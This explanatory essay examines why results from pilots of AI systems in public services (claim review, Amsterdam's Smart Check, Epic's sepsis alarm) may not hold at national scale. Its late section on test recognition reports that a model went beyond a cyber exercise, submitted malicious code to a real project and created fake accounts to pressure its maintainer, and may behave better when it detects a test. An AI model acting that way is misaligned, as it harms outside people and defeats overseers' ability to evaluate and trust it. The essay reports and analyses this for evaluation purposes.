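Some effects appear only after a program grows past a certain size. Imagine an appeals body that can decide 10,000 cases a month and receives 8,500. A pilot of AI claim review adds 1,000 appeals a month, and the body decides all 9,500 on time. If the national program adds 8,000 appeals a month, the body will receive 16,500 and its backlog will grow by 6,500 every month. After a year, 78,000 cases will be waiting, and a new appeal will take almost eight months to reach the front of the queue.

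The AI system is no less accurate than in the pilot, and people appeal just as often. Evaluators who reported that the pilot caused no delays were right, but they should also have reported that the body's spare capacity had fallen from 1,500 cases a month to 500. The program could grow to only one and a half times the size of the pilot before a backlog formed, and a national program would need a body with 65% more capacity.

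A comparison group won't reveal that a pilot has lengthened waits for appeals if everyone uses the same appeals body. Suppose the pilot adds 2,000 appeals a month, enough to create a backlog. If the body takes cases in order of arrival, people in the comparison areas will wait just as long as those in the pilot. A difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change in waiting times between the two groups, will then show no effect, even though the pilot has lengthened waits across the whole country.

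People will also change how they use appeals. If waits grow long, some doctors will stop appealing, and the queue will shrink without any fall in wrongful denials. AI could instead increase appeals by making them easier to write. Suppose vendors deny 40,000 requests a month nationally and doctors appeal 20% of them, which gives the 8,000 appeals in the example. If doctors used AI to draft appeals and contested 50%, there would be 20,000. A clinic has little reason to set up such software for a few services in a temporary pilot, but much more once every clinic in the country faces the same reviews. The appeal rate in the pilot would then be a poor guide to the national one. The agency might respond by using AI to decide appeals too, which the pilot wouldn't have tested.

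Growth can also make a program work better. A hospital may not redesign its discharge process for a pilot that covers a tenth of its patients, but it might for a program that covers half. Consistent with this, spillovers in the joint replacement study were larger at hospitals with more patients in the pilot. Officials therefore can't assume that a pilot's effect will shrink at national scale.

### When one system makes the same mistakes everywhere

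Different human reviewers make different mistakes. If one AI system reviews every case in the country, a patient it wrongly denies is likely to get the same answer a second time. Errors could therefore do more damage nationally than in the pilot, even at the same rate, because people would have fewer ways around them.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that when two employers both switch from their own judgement to a shared algorithm, they can end up with worse hires overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than either employer.

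In an invented example, two firms each hire one person from a large pool that contains one outstanding candidate. Each firm's recruiters independently rank her first 50% of the time. An algorithm available to both firms ranks her first 60% of the time and second 12% of the time. If both firms rely on their recruiters, both miss her 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time, so one of them hires her 75% of the time. If both use the algorithm, one of them hires her only when she is in its top two, which is 72% of the time. Yet neither firm would go back to its recruiters while the other kept using the algorithm, because its chance of hiring her would fall from 36% to 35%, assuming the firms are equally likely to hire first.

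The size of this loss depends on the market. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave. Government reviewers also don't compete for cases as employers compete for candidates. In both settings, though, a second opinion is worth more if it is independent of the first.

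To put a number on that, suppose two reviewers assess the same valid request, and they wrongly deny shares p₁ and p₂ of such requests. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both wrongly deny is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to study how often two language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, both accept a false statement. They tested 15 models that anyone can download. Using one method of reading a model's judgement from its internal activity, they found an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. The table applies those correlations to two reviewers who each wrongly deny 10% of valid requests:

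| Second reviewer | Correlation (ρ) | Requests that both wrongly deny |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 1.0% |
| Language model from a different family | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Language model from the same family | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| The same system, which always gives the same answer | 1 | 10.0% |

A second model reviewer helps, but both reviewers miss the same mistake three or four times as often as they would if they were independent. Choosing a model from another family makes little difference. In the study, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false statements, compared with 8.9% for models from different families. With another method of reading the models' judgements, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

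Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) also found stronger correlations among the most accurate models it tested. More accurate models make fewer mistakes in total, but agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

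Adding more models has limited value for the same reason. Hossain and colleagues used ten AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21. A standard formula, 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21), makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model had the correct answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select it.

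Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared judgement affects individuals. Twenty firms ranked applicants for the same job, and each interviewed its top quarter. If the firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so error doesn't explain the whole gap. But if one model underrated an applicant, they couldn't count on another to rate them correctly. The six companies in WISeR may also make many of the same mistakes, particularly if they build on similar models.

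Measured correlations vary widely with the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three older models' forecasts on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that any such measurement depends on which models and questions researchers choose, and on how much agreement they would expect from independent judges. Even people answering independently will often choose the same wrong answer if it is very tempting.

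The natural benchmark for a government is therefore how often two human reviewers make the same mistake on the same cases. An agency could measure this during a pilot by sending a sample of requests to the AI system and to several clinicians who can't see its answers. An expert panel would then settle the disputed cases and check a sample of those on which everyone agreed. The comparison is easiest while much of the country still has experienced reviewers who work without the system.

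## How rare a harm, and in which groups, can a pilot detect?

A pilot of AI claim review that handles 20,000 requests without serious harm to anyone does not show that the system is safe. If the system seriously harms one person in 10,000, a pilot of this size will produce two cases on average, but about one time in seven it will produce none.

To find the highest rate of harm that is compatible with a clean record, let p be the true chance of harm per case. If cases are independent, the chance that none of n cases ends in harm is

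(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

This chance falls to 5% when np = −ln(0.05), which is almost exactly 3. The upper limit on p, at 95% confidence, is therefore

3/n.

If a pilot finds no harm in n cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on the harm rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 20,000 cases without harm, the limit is 1.5 per 10,000, or 300 harms in a national program with two million cases. Lowering the limit to 30 harms would take 200,000 cases without harm. A single harm among the 20,000 would raise the limit from 300 to about 470.

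The rule also assumes that evaluators notice every harm. If they notice only one in ten, the limit rises to 30/n, and the same clean record is consistent with up to 3,000 harms nationally.

### Harms that also happen without the system

The rule of three works best when the cause of a harm is obvious. But some patients will need emergency care whether or not an AI system reviewed their treatment, so evaluators must compare how often this happens with the system and without it. The number of people they need in each group, or "arm", is roughly

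16p(1 − p)/d²,

where p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The 16 is a rounded value of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 2 reflects chance variation in both arms, 1.96 is the threshold for significance in standard errors, and 0.84 is the extra margin needed for an 80% chance of passing it.

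| Rate without the system | Rate with the system | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 3,900 |
| 1.0% | 1.2% | 43,500 |
| 1.0% | 1.1% | 166,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 240,000 |

A rise in the harm rate from 1.0% to 1.2% would mean 4,000 more harms in two million cases. A pilot with 20,000 people per arm would miss that rise about half the time.

### Why six states are a small sample

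The formula treats every patient as independent, but patients at the same hospital share doctors, software and local habits. If each hospital contributes m patients, evaluators must multiply the sample size by the "design effect",

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the share of the total variation in outcomes that comes from differences between hospitals. Even a small ρ matters. With 500 patients per hospital and ρ = 0.01, the design effect is about 6, so detecting the rise from 1.0% to 1.2% takes about 260,000 people per arm instead of 43,500. That is roughly 520 hospitals per arm.

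The problem is worse when an agency assigns whole states. Suppose six states contribute 100,000 patients each and ρ is only 0.001. The design effect is 101, so the 600,000 patients provide as much information as about 5,900 independent ones. Doubling the number of patients in each state would add only about 30 to this effective sample size, which cannot exceed 6/ρ, or 6,000, however many patients the pilot includes.

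Difference-in-differences removes stable differences between states, so the relevant ρ depends on how much changes over time differ from state to state. This ρ may be smaller, but the ceiling of 6/ρ still applies.

Finding no harm in a pilot is also weaker evidence of safety when harms cluster by site. For example, a fault might occur only at hospitals whose record systems send the AI incomplete data. A pilot in ten randomly chosen hospitals has ten chances to include such a hospital, no matter how many patients each one treats. If none of the ten has the fault, up to 26% of hospitals nationwide could still have it. If a fault affects whole states and none of six randomly chosen states has it, up to 39% of states could still have it.

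### Harm to a small group

If a group makes up 2% of the 20,000 participants, the pilot includes only 400 of its members. Three divided by 400 is 0.75%, a limit 50 times higher than for participants as a whole. In a national program with two million cases, 40,000 would involve members of this group, and 0.75% of those is 300. A pilot that finds no harms in this group therefore can't rule out 300 of them nationally.

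An overall average can hide a large increase in harm to a small group. Suppose a group makes up 2% of participants, and the system doubles the group's rate of harm from 1% to 2% without affecting anyone else. The overall rate rises only from 1.00% to 1.02%, and detecting that increase would take about four million people per arm. Analyzing the group separately would take only about 2,400 of its members per arm. The pilot would still need about 118,000 people per arm to include that many, unless the agency deliberately included more people from the group.

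Checking more groups also makes false alarms more likely. Evaluators who test 20 groups at the 5% level should expect one false alarm on average, even if the system treats all the groups alike. They can reduce this risk by naming the most important groups before the pilot starts and testing any surprising result on new cases.

### Harms that nobody records

Larger samples don't help if a harm never enters the data. WISeR's appeal statistics, for example, leave out patients whose doctors cancelled treatment after a denial. Other people may be entitled to a benefit but never apply, perhaps because they fear an investigation.

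Suppose an AI system wrongly denies requests from 2,000 people. If a tenth of them appeal and all of those appeals succeed, the agency will record 200 errors. A second agency that wrongly denied only 400 people would also record 200 errors if half of them appealed and won. The number of successful appeals therefore doesn't show how many people were wrongly denied.

The first agency could use an audit to estimate how many people it wrongly denied, whether or not they appealed. It could pick 400 denials at random and have experts decide each case afresh, without seeing the AI system's answer. They would find about 80 wrongful denials, or 20%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. The agency could then estimate that it had wrongly denied between 1,600 and 2,400 people.

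The audit should include approvals as well as denials. An agency can reduce wrongful denials by approving nearly everything, and auditors who look only at denials will miss the wrongful approvals that result. In medicine, a wrongful approval can expose a patient to a needless operation. But when errors are rare, auditors' mistakes can distort the result. If 1% of approvals are wrong, and auditors catch all of them but also wrongly reject 2% of the correct ones, they will report an error rate of about 3%.

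Random samples are especially useful for systems that choose whom to investigate. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands' human rights institute, explains that checking one group more often uncovers more violations in that group, which can make its members seem less honest than they are. Developers who then train software on those checks may build in the same distortion.

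A Swedish case shows what a random sample adds. The country's social insurance agency used machine learning to pick out suspicious claims from parents who had stayed home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* analysed 6,129 investigations from 2017, of which the software had selected 5,082 and the agency had picked 1,047 at random.

In the random cases, women made no more mistakes than men, yet the software was more than 1.5 times as likely to select them. The selected cases alone would have made the software look fairer, because its suspicions were correct almost as often for women as for men. The agency replied that being wrongly selected was not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always made the final decision. But an investigation can be intrusive even if it ends in the claimant's favour.

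An audit of applications can't find people who never applied. To detect them, an agency would have to survey people who seem eligible, or compare the number of applications inside and outside the pilot.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair system

Amsterdam took more care over these problems than most governments. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, software to identify welfare applications that needed investigation. Caseworkers normally did this screening. Investigators could then ask for bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of incorrect applications, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

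Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. Its method let staff see how each characteristic affected the score. The developers left out gender, age and nationality, as well as postal codes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They trained the software on about 3,400 past investigations.

The city then tested it on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff investigated the flagged applications again, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

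| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who didn't need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. Both can be true because, according to the city's data, a larger share of the non-Dutch applicants needed investigation. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The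 city also checked its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch ones.

No measure can settle whether such a difference is lawful. Weerts notes that a court must also consider whether the policy has a legitimate aim, is necessary to achieve it, and imposes a proportionate burden.

To correct the bias by nationality, the developers reweighted the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. In the standard version of this method, each case's weight is

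expected share of such cases ÷ actual share of such cases,

where the expected share is what the data would contain if nationality and the need for investigation were unrelated. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 past cases involved people with a non-Western nationality, and that 500 of the 1,000 needed investigation. If the two were unrelated, 200 cases would be in both categories. If the actual number is 240, each of those cases gets a weight of 200/240, or 0.83. Cases involving non-Western applicants who did not need investigation get a weight above 1.

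The correction made wrongful flags about equally common among Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the existing data. In internal tests, the software was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Before the pilot, the city told the public in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic.

But reweighting can move errors from one group to another. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated 3,000 medical datasets and found that when a small group had a higher rate of illness, about three-quarters of the apparent improvement in fairness came from missing more sick people in that group. Overall accuracy barely changed, so measuring it would not have revealed the problem. In Amsterdam, Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting had increased the gap in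 wrongful flags between full-time parents and other applicants. The city hadn't checked whether applicants had children.

### What the live pilot found

For about three months in 2023, the city used Smart Check to screen nearly 1,600 live applications. Bias returned, but against different groups:

| Process | Sex more often wrongly flagged | Nationality more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women | Dutch |
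| First version, before the pilot | Men, by 14% | Non-Dutch, by about 30% |
| Reweighted version, in the pilot | Women, by 22% | Dutch |

Smart Check also increased the number of investigations, and its flags were right about as often as the caseworkers' had been. Earlier tests had not predicted this, probably because the training data differed so much from ordinary applications. More than half of the past cases in that data needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

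An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose software flags 70% of applications that need investigation and 25% of those that don't. If half of 1,000 applications need investigation, it flags 350 correctly and 125 wrongly, so 74% of its flags are right. If only 100 need investigation, it flags 70 correctly and 225 wrongly, so just 24% are right. The software distinguishes the two kinds of application equally well in both cases. Lighthouse suggests that the city could have reduced the excess flags by raising the risk score at which Smart Check flagged an application.

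It is harder to explain why the bias reversed. The developers seem to have evaluated their correction on data they already had, so it may not have worked for new applicants. People also had to decide which flags were wrong, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. The bias in the live pilot matched the bias found among caseworkers, so the staff who judged the flags may have contributed to it. Chance could also have contributed.

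### How certain were the group differences?

For the difference between men and women, the answer depends on how common wrongful flags were. The table assumes that the pilot included 800 men and 800 women and that women were wrongly flagged 22% more often, as reported. The rates for men are invented:

| Men wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged | Difference, with 95% confidence interval | Applications needed to detect it |
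|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.1% | 1.1 points (−1.1 to 3.3) | 13,900 |
| 10% | 12.2% | 2.2 points (−0.9 to 5.3) | 6,500 |
| 20% | 24.4% | 4.4 points (0.3 to 8.5) | 2,900 |

At the two lower rates, chance could easily explain the difference. At 20%, the difference would be just statistically significant, but the pilot would still have been smaller than a planner would want. Lighthouse Reports also compared groups by age, citizenship and parenthood, making eight comparisons in all. Even if the software had treated everyone equally, eight independent comparisons would have a 34% chance of producing at least one significant result. The underlying numbers are also somewhat uncertain, because the city couldn't exactly reproduce its earlier results when it reran parts of the analysis.

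The pilot could reveal even less about combinations of characteristics. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that balancing errors by nationality might leave migrant women, or those in certain neighbourhoods, worse off. A group that made up 2% of the pilot would have had only 32 members. If 10% of applicants were wrongly flagged overall, about three members of that group would be. Six wrongful flags would make the group's rate look about double the average, but chance alone would produce six or more about 9% of the time.

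The pilot also lacked good information about the applications Smart Check didn't flag. Under the procedure in the Algorithm Register, ordinary benefits staff handled these and could refer one for investigation if something seemed wrong, but any mistakes they overlooked would have stayed hidden. The city could have estimated the number of overlooked mistakes by having experts review a random sample of unflagged files, ideally without contacting the applicants.

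Accounts differ on whether the city had a live comparison with caseworkers. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the software, but Lighthouse says Smart Check fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. The register describes staff checking the software's flags, which isn't the same as screening every application independently. If Lighthouse is right, the city could compare Smart Check only with caseworkers' earlier decisions about other applicants.

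### The decision to stop

Rutger Groot Wassink, who oversaw social affairs for the city, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that showed "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the software wasn't discriminating. He and others on the project wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it.

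A pilot of 1,600 applications could not have provided the assurance de Koning described. Even if Smart Check had wrongly flagged 10% of men and 10% of women in the pilot, the true rates could still have differed by about three percentage points. A year of testing at the pilot's pace would have narrowed that margin by covering about 6,400 applications. That is roughly enough to detect a relative difference of 22%, such as a rate of 10% for men and 12.2% for women.

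Smart Check was supposed to reduce investigations and find more of the applications that needed them. It had done neither, and that was a better reason to stop than the uncertain evidence of bias. More testing would have exposed more applicants to needless investigations in the hope that a revised version would do better.

Some critics would have objected even if the results had been better. In March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory group that included welfare recipients, had called for the city to abandon the experiment. The developers had removed age and used fewer characteristics in response to its feedback, but the council still considered the software disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. De Zwart objected to judging people by the past behaviour of others, and asked why the city didn't build software to find people who were entitled to welfare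 but hadn't applied. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, questioned whether that money could have paid for more personal contact with residents.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that the city had gone back to a process with biases of its own. The council members who opposed the software agreed that the old process was discriminatory but didn't think this justified accepting a new one. Amsterdam promised to publish a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

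## Will the AI system that goes national be the one that was tested?

Amsterdam corrected Smart Check before its live pilot, and the corrected version was biased against different groups than the original was. An AI system can change just as much between a pilot and national use. The vendor may update the software, offices elsewhere may keep different records, and reviewers may have less time for each case. Some AI systems may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

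### How often the software changes

AI software can change a great deal over the six years planned for WISeR, judging by test reports from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that examines advanced AI. In November 2025 it published tests of Claude Opus 4.5, from the US company Anthropic. By April 2026 it was reporting on Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, and in July it tested Mythos 5. Its reports also covered OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September.

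A vendor that updates its system every six months would use 12 versions during a six-year pilot. Suppose the pilot handles 40,000 cases a year and seriously harms nobody. By the rule of three, 240,000 cases without serious harm put the upper limit on the average rate of such harm at 3/240,000, or 1 in 80,000. But the latest version, which would go national, handled only the last 20,000 cases. The limit for that version alone is 3/20,000, or about 1 in 6,700. Evaluators can apply the 1 in 80,000 limit to it only if they have reason to believe that all 12 versions were about equally safe.

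The agency could instead freeze the software for the whole pilot. It would then know exactly what it had tested, but by the end it would have six-year-old software that the vendor might no longer support.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, offers a compromise in its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A company applying to sell a device that uses AI can include a plan for future changes. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each one, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the company will develop,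 test and introduce them, and assess their likely effects.

Suppose a company sells software that warns hospitals about adult patients with a dangerous infection, and wants to retrain it every year to reduce false alarms. Its plan would specify which patient data it will use and what a new version must achieve, such as catching at least 80% of infections with fewer false alarms than before. If the retrained version passes, the company can release it and tell hospitals what has changed. If it fails, hospitals keep the old version. Extending the software to children would go beyond its approved use, so the company would have to apply again.

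A plan like this protects patients only as well as its tests do, and the company normally runs those tests itself. An updated version could also pass the accuracy tests but change how doctors respond to its warnings. US law generally doesn't treat software for processing insurance claims as a medical device, so an agency that wanted a similar plan for AI claim review would have to write it into the vendor's contract.

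### One sepsis alarm in different hospitals

Software may perform differently in a new place even if nobody updates it. A well-known example is an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a maker of hospital records software, released the alarm in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It gives each patient a risk score and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

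Researchers usually judge such a score by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) notes that the alarm missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, even though it sent alerts for 18% of stays. These figures imply that only about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis.

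Part of the gap arose because Epic had defined the illness by its treatment, whereas the researchers used diagnostic criteria from Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The alarm also used antibiotic orders to calculate its score, so the score could rise after a doctor had begun treatment. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests elsewhere with AUROCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83.

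Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using records of their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, all of which had made that adjustment:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
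| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, but no single threshold would suit them all. At Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. At Michigan's threshold of 14, Emory would have many more false alarms. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee useful alerts. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

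Wong and colleagues suggest that the alarm is better at detecting infections patients arrive with than those that develop in hospital, which are more common at specialist centres. Laboratory speed also matters, because the software can't give a reliable score during a patient's first hour without a blood count. The researchers therefore had to leave out 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan but only 10% at Emory.

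Changing the definition of sepsis can change the result even when the software and patients stay the same. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version at nine Massachusetts hospitals for almost six months without showing its scores to staff. The AUROC was 0.85 under a CDC definition, 0.89 under one common in research and 0.94 under one based on Medicare's quality rules. With the research definition, it fell to 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a lactate test, which is often a sign of suspected sepsis. It didn't fall when they used orders for blood cultures or antibiotics as the cut-off. The alarm may give less advance warning than the 0.89 suggests, but how much less depends on when doctors first suspected sepsis.

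Neither study measured whether the alarm saved lives, but they do show that an agency planning to expand a pilot needs more than an average across sites. The range of AUROCs across four health systems, 0.82 to 0.92, gives some idea of how much a fifth might differ. The agency would still need to check the alert threshold at the fifth system before staff there relied on the alerts.

### Less time for each case

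An AI system also includes the people who review its output, and their number may not grow with the program. Suppose 20 reviewers each spend six hours a day on cases, a total of 7,200 minutes. The table compares a pilot with a national program that keeps the same staff. The error and detection rates are invented:

| | Pilot | National program |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per day | 600 | 7,200 |
| Review time per case | 12 minutes | 1 minute |
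| Wrong AI recommendations (5% of cases) | 30 | 360 |
| Share of these that reviewers catch | 60% | 10% |
| Mistakes that get through | 12 | 324 |

The number of cases rises 12-fold and the number of uncorrected mistakes 27-fold, although the software is as accurate as before. To keep 12 minutes per case, the agency would need 240 reviewers. A rule like WISeR's, which requires a clinician to review every denial, would not prevent the rise in uncorrected mistakes, because a one-minute review still counts. If reviewers spent at least 12 minutes on each case, the current 20 could cover only 600 of the 7,200.

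The drop from 60% to 10% is a guess, and evidence on time pressure is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples and judged whether it was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice. In another 29, they corrected a mistake after correct advice. Time pressure didn't change the 7% rate, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. A deadline in an experiment also differs from months of reviewing hundreds of cases a day.

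That 7% understates how persuasive wrong advice can be, because it includes assessments in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. To measure over-reliance, researchers need to look only at cases where the person starts with the right answer and the AI offers a wrong one. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) did this with 46 physicians, who first answered questions about skin disease on their own, then saw an AI answer with sources and could change their answer.

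The AI raised overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician dropped the correct answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%). *Stuck on Suggestions* measures this as a share of all decisions, which here would be 17 of 736, or 2%.

The sources made a large difference. When physicians thought at least one source supported the AI's wrong answer, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. When they saw no such support, they gave it up in only 2 of 25. The numbers are small and the questions came from medical tests, but the result matters for claim review because an AI system that cites a coverage rule for a mistaken denial may be more convincing than one that gives no reason. The physicians had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which a reviewer in a hurry may not do.

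Explanations may not protect people from bad AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even when the software showed them visually what the advice was based on. It also cites trials in which doctors working with AI did no better than the AI alone, so officials can't assume that adding a human reviewer makes a system safer.

Reviewers can also trust an AI system too little. In Chanda's experiment, physicians who were wrong rejected correct advice in 61 of 171 cases. False alarms may encourage this. Wong and colleagues calculated that hospitals would have to handle 21 to 35 sepsis alerts to catch one case that developed in the next 12 hours, and staff who see that many may start to ignore them.

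An agency could measure these effects before expanding by giving some of the pilot's reviewers the workload they would have in the national program. To keep people safe, a second team could check every decision before it took effect. If the busier reviewers caught far fewer mistakes than their colleagues, the agency would know how much extra staff the national program needed. The test might still miss slower changes, such as reviewers losing the skill to judge cases without the AI.

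### Software that recognises a test

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though the attempt caused no real-world harm.

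The institute then repeated the exercise in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. UK AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were in a test.

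That makes the improvement hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree on whether it came from better training or from awareness of the test. In an assessment of similar incidents in September, Anthropic had hypothesised that a decline in biased reasoning came from changes in training. It also acknowledged that its checks before release had not warned of such severe misbehaviour.

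Some arithmetic shows why the cause matters. Suppose a system makes serious mistakes in 1% of the cases it recognises as tests and in 5% of all others. If it recognises a share r of test cases, the test will find an error rate of

r × 1% + (1 − r) × 5%.

In testing, an older version that recognises 20% of test cases as tests has a serious error rate of 4.2%, and a newer one that recognises 80% has a rate of 1.8%. The rate seems to have fallen by more than half, but in live use both versions make serious mistakes in 5% of cases.

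None of this shows that software for benefits or medical claims would behave well in a pilot and badly afterwards. Mythos 5 was working on a hacking task, with internet access and without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. The Epic alarm can't detect a test, because it only turns medical data into a score. The concern applies mainly to systems built on large language models, which can pick up clues that a case is artificial, such as a patient file with an implausibly tidy history. Even if a system's output identifies a case as a test, that doesn't prove the system acts differently as a result, and a system could detect a test without its output showing it.

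A live pilot uses real cases, so the system is less likely to behave differently because it recognizes a test. The risk is greater when a vendor checks an update on invented cases. The agency can reduce it by auditing a random sample of ordinary decisions after the system has made them. Test designers can also make their cases more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that AI models couldn't reliably distinguish from real use. Even so, when two Claude models made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research in tests reported in April 2026, UK AISI said it couldn't rule out that awareness of the test had affected the result.

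Good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence if the system may have recognised the test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the system reasoned that the situation was simulated.

### What evidence carries over to a new version?

Updates often improve a system, and insisting on the piloted version can do harm. Epic's second sepsis alarm performed better than the first at all four sites, yet in August 2025 more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first. Requiring a new six-year pilot for every update would keep agencies on outdated software.

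Much of what officials learn from a pilot doesn't depend on which version of the AI system they tested. They find out whether offices can send complete records and how many people know how to appeal. They also collect cases that experts have judged, which they can use to test each update.

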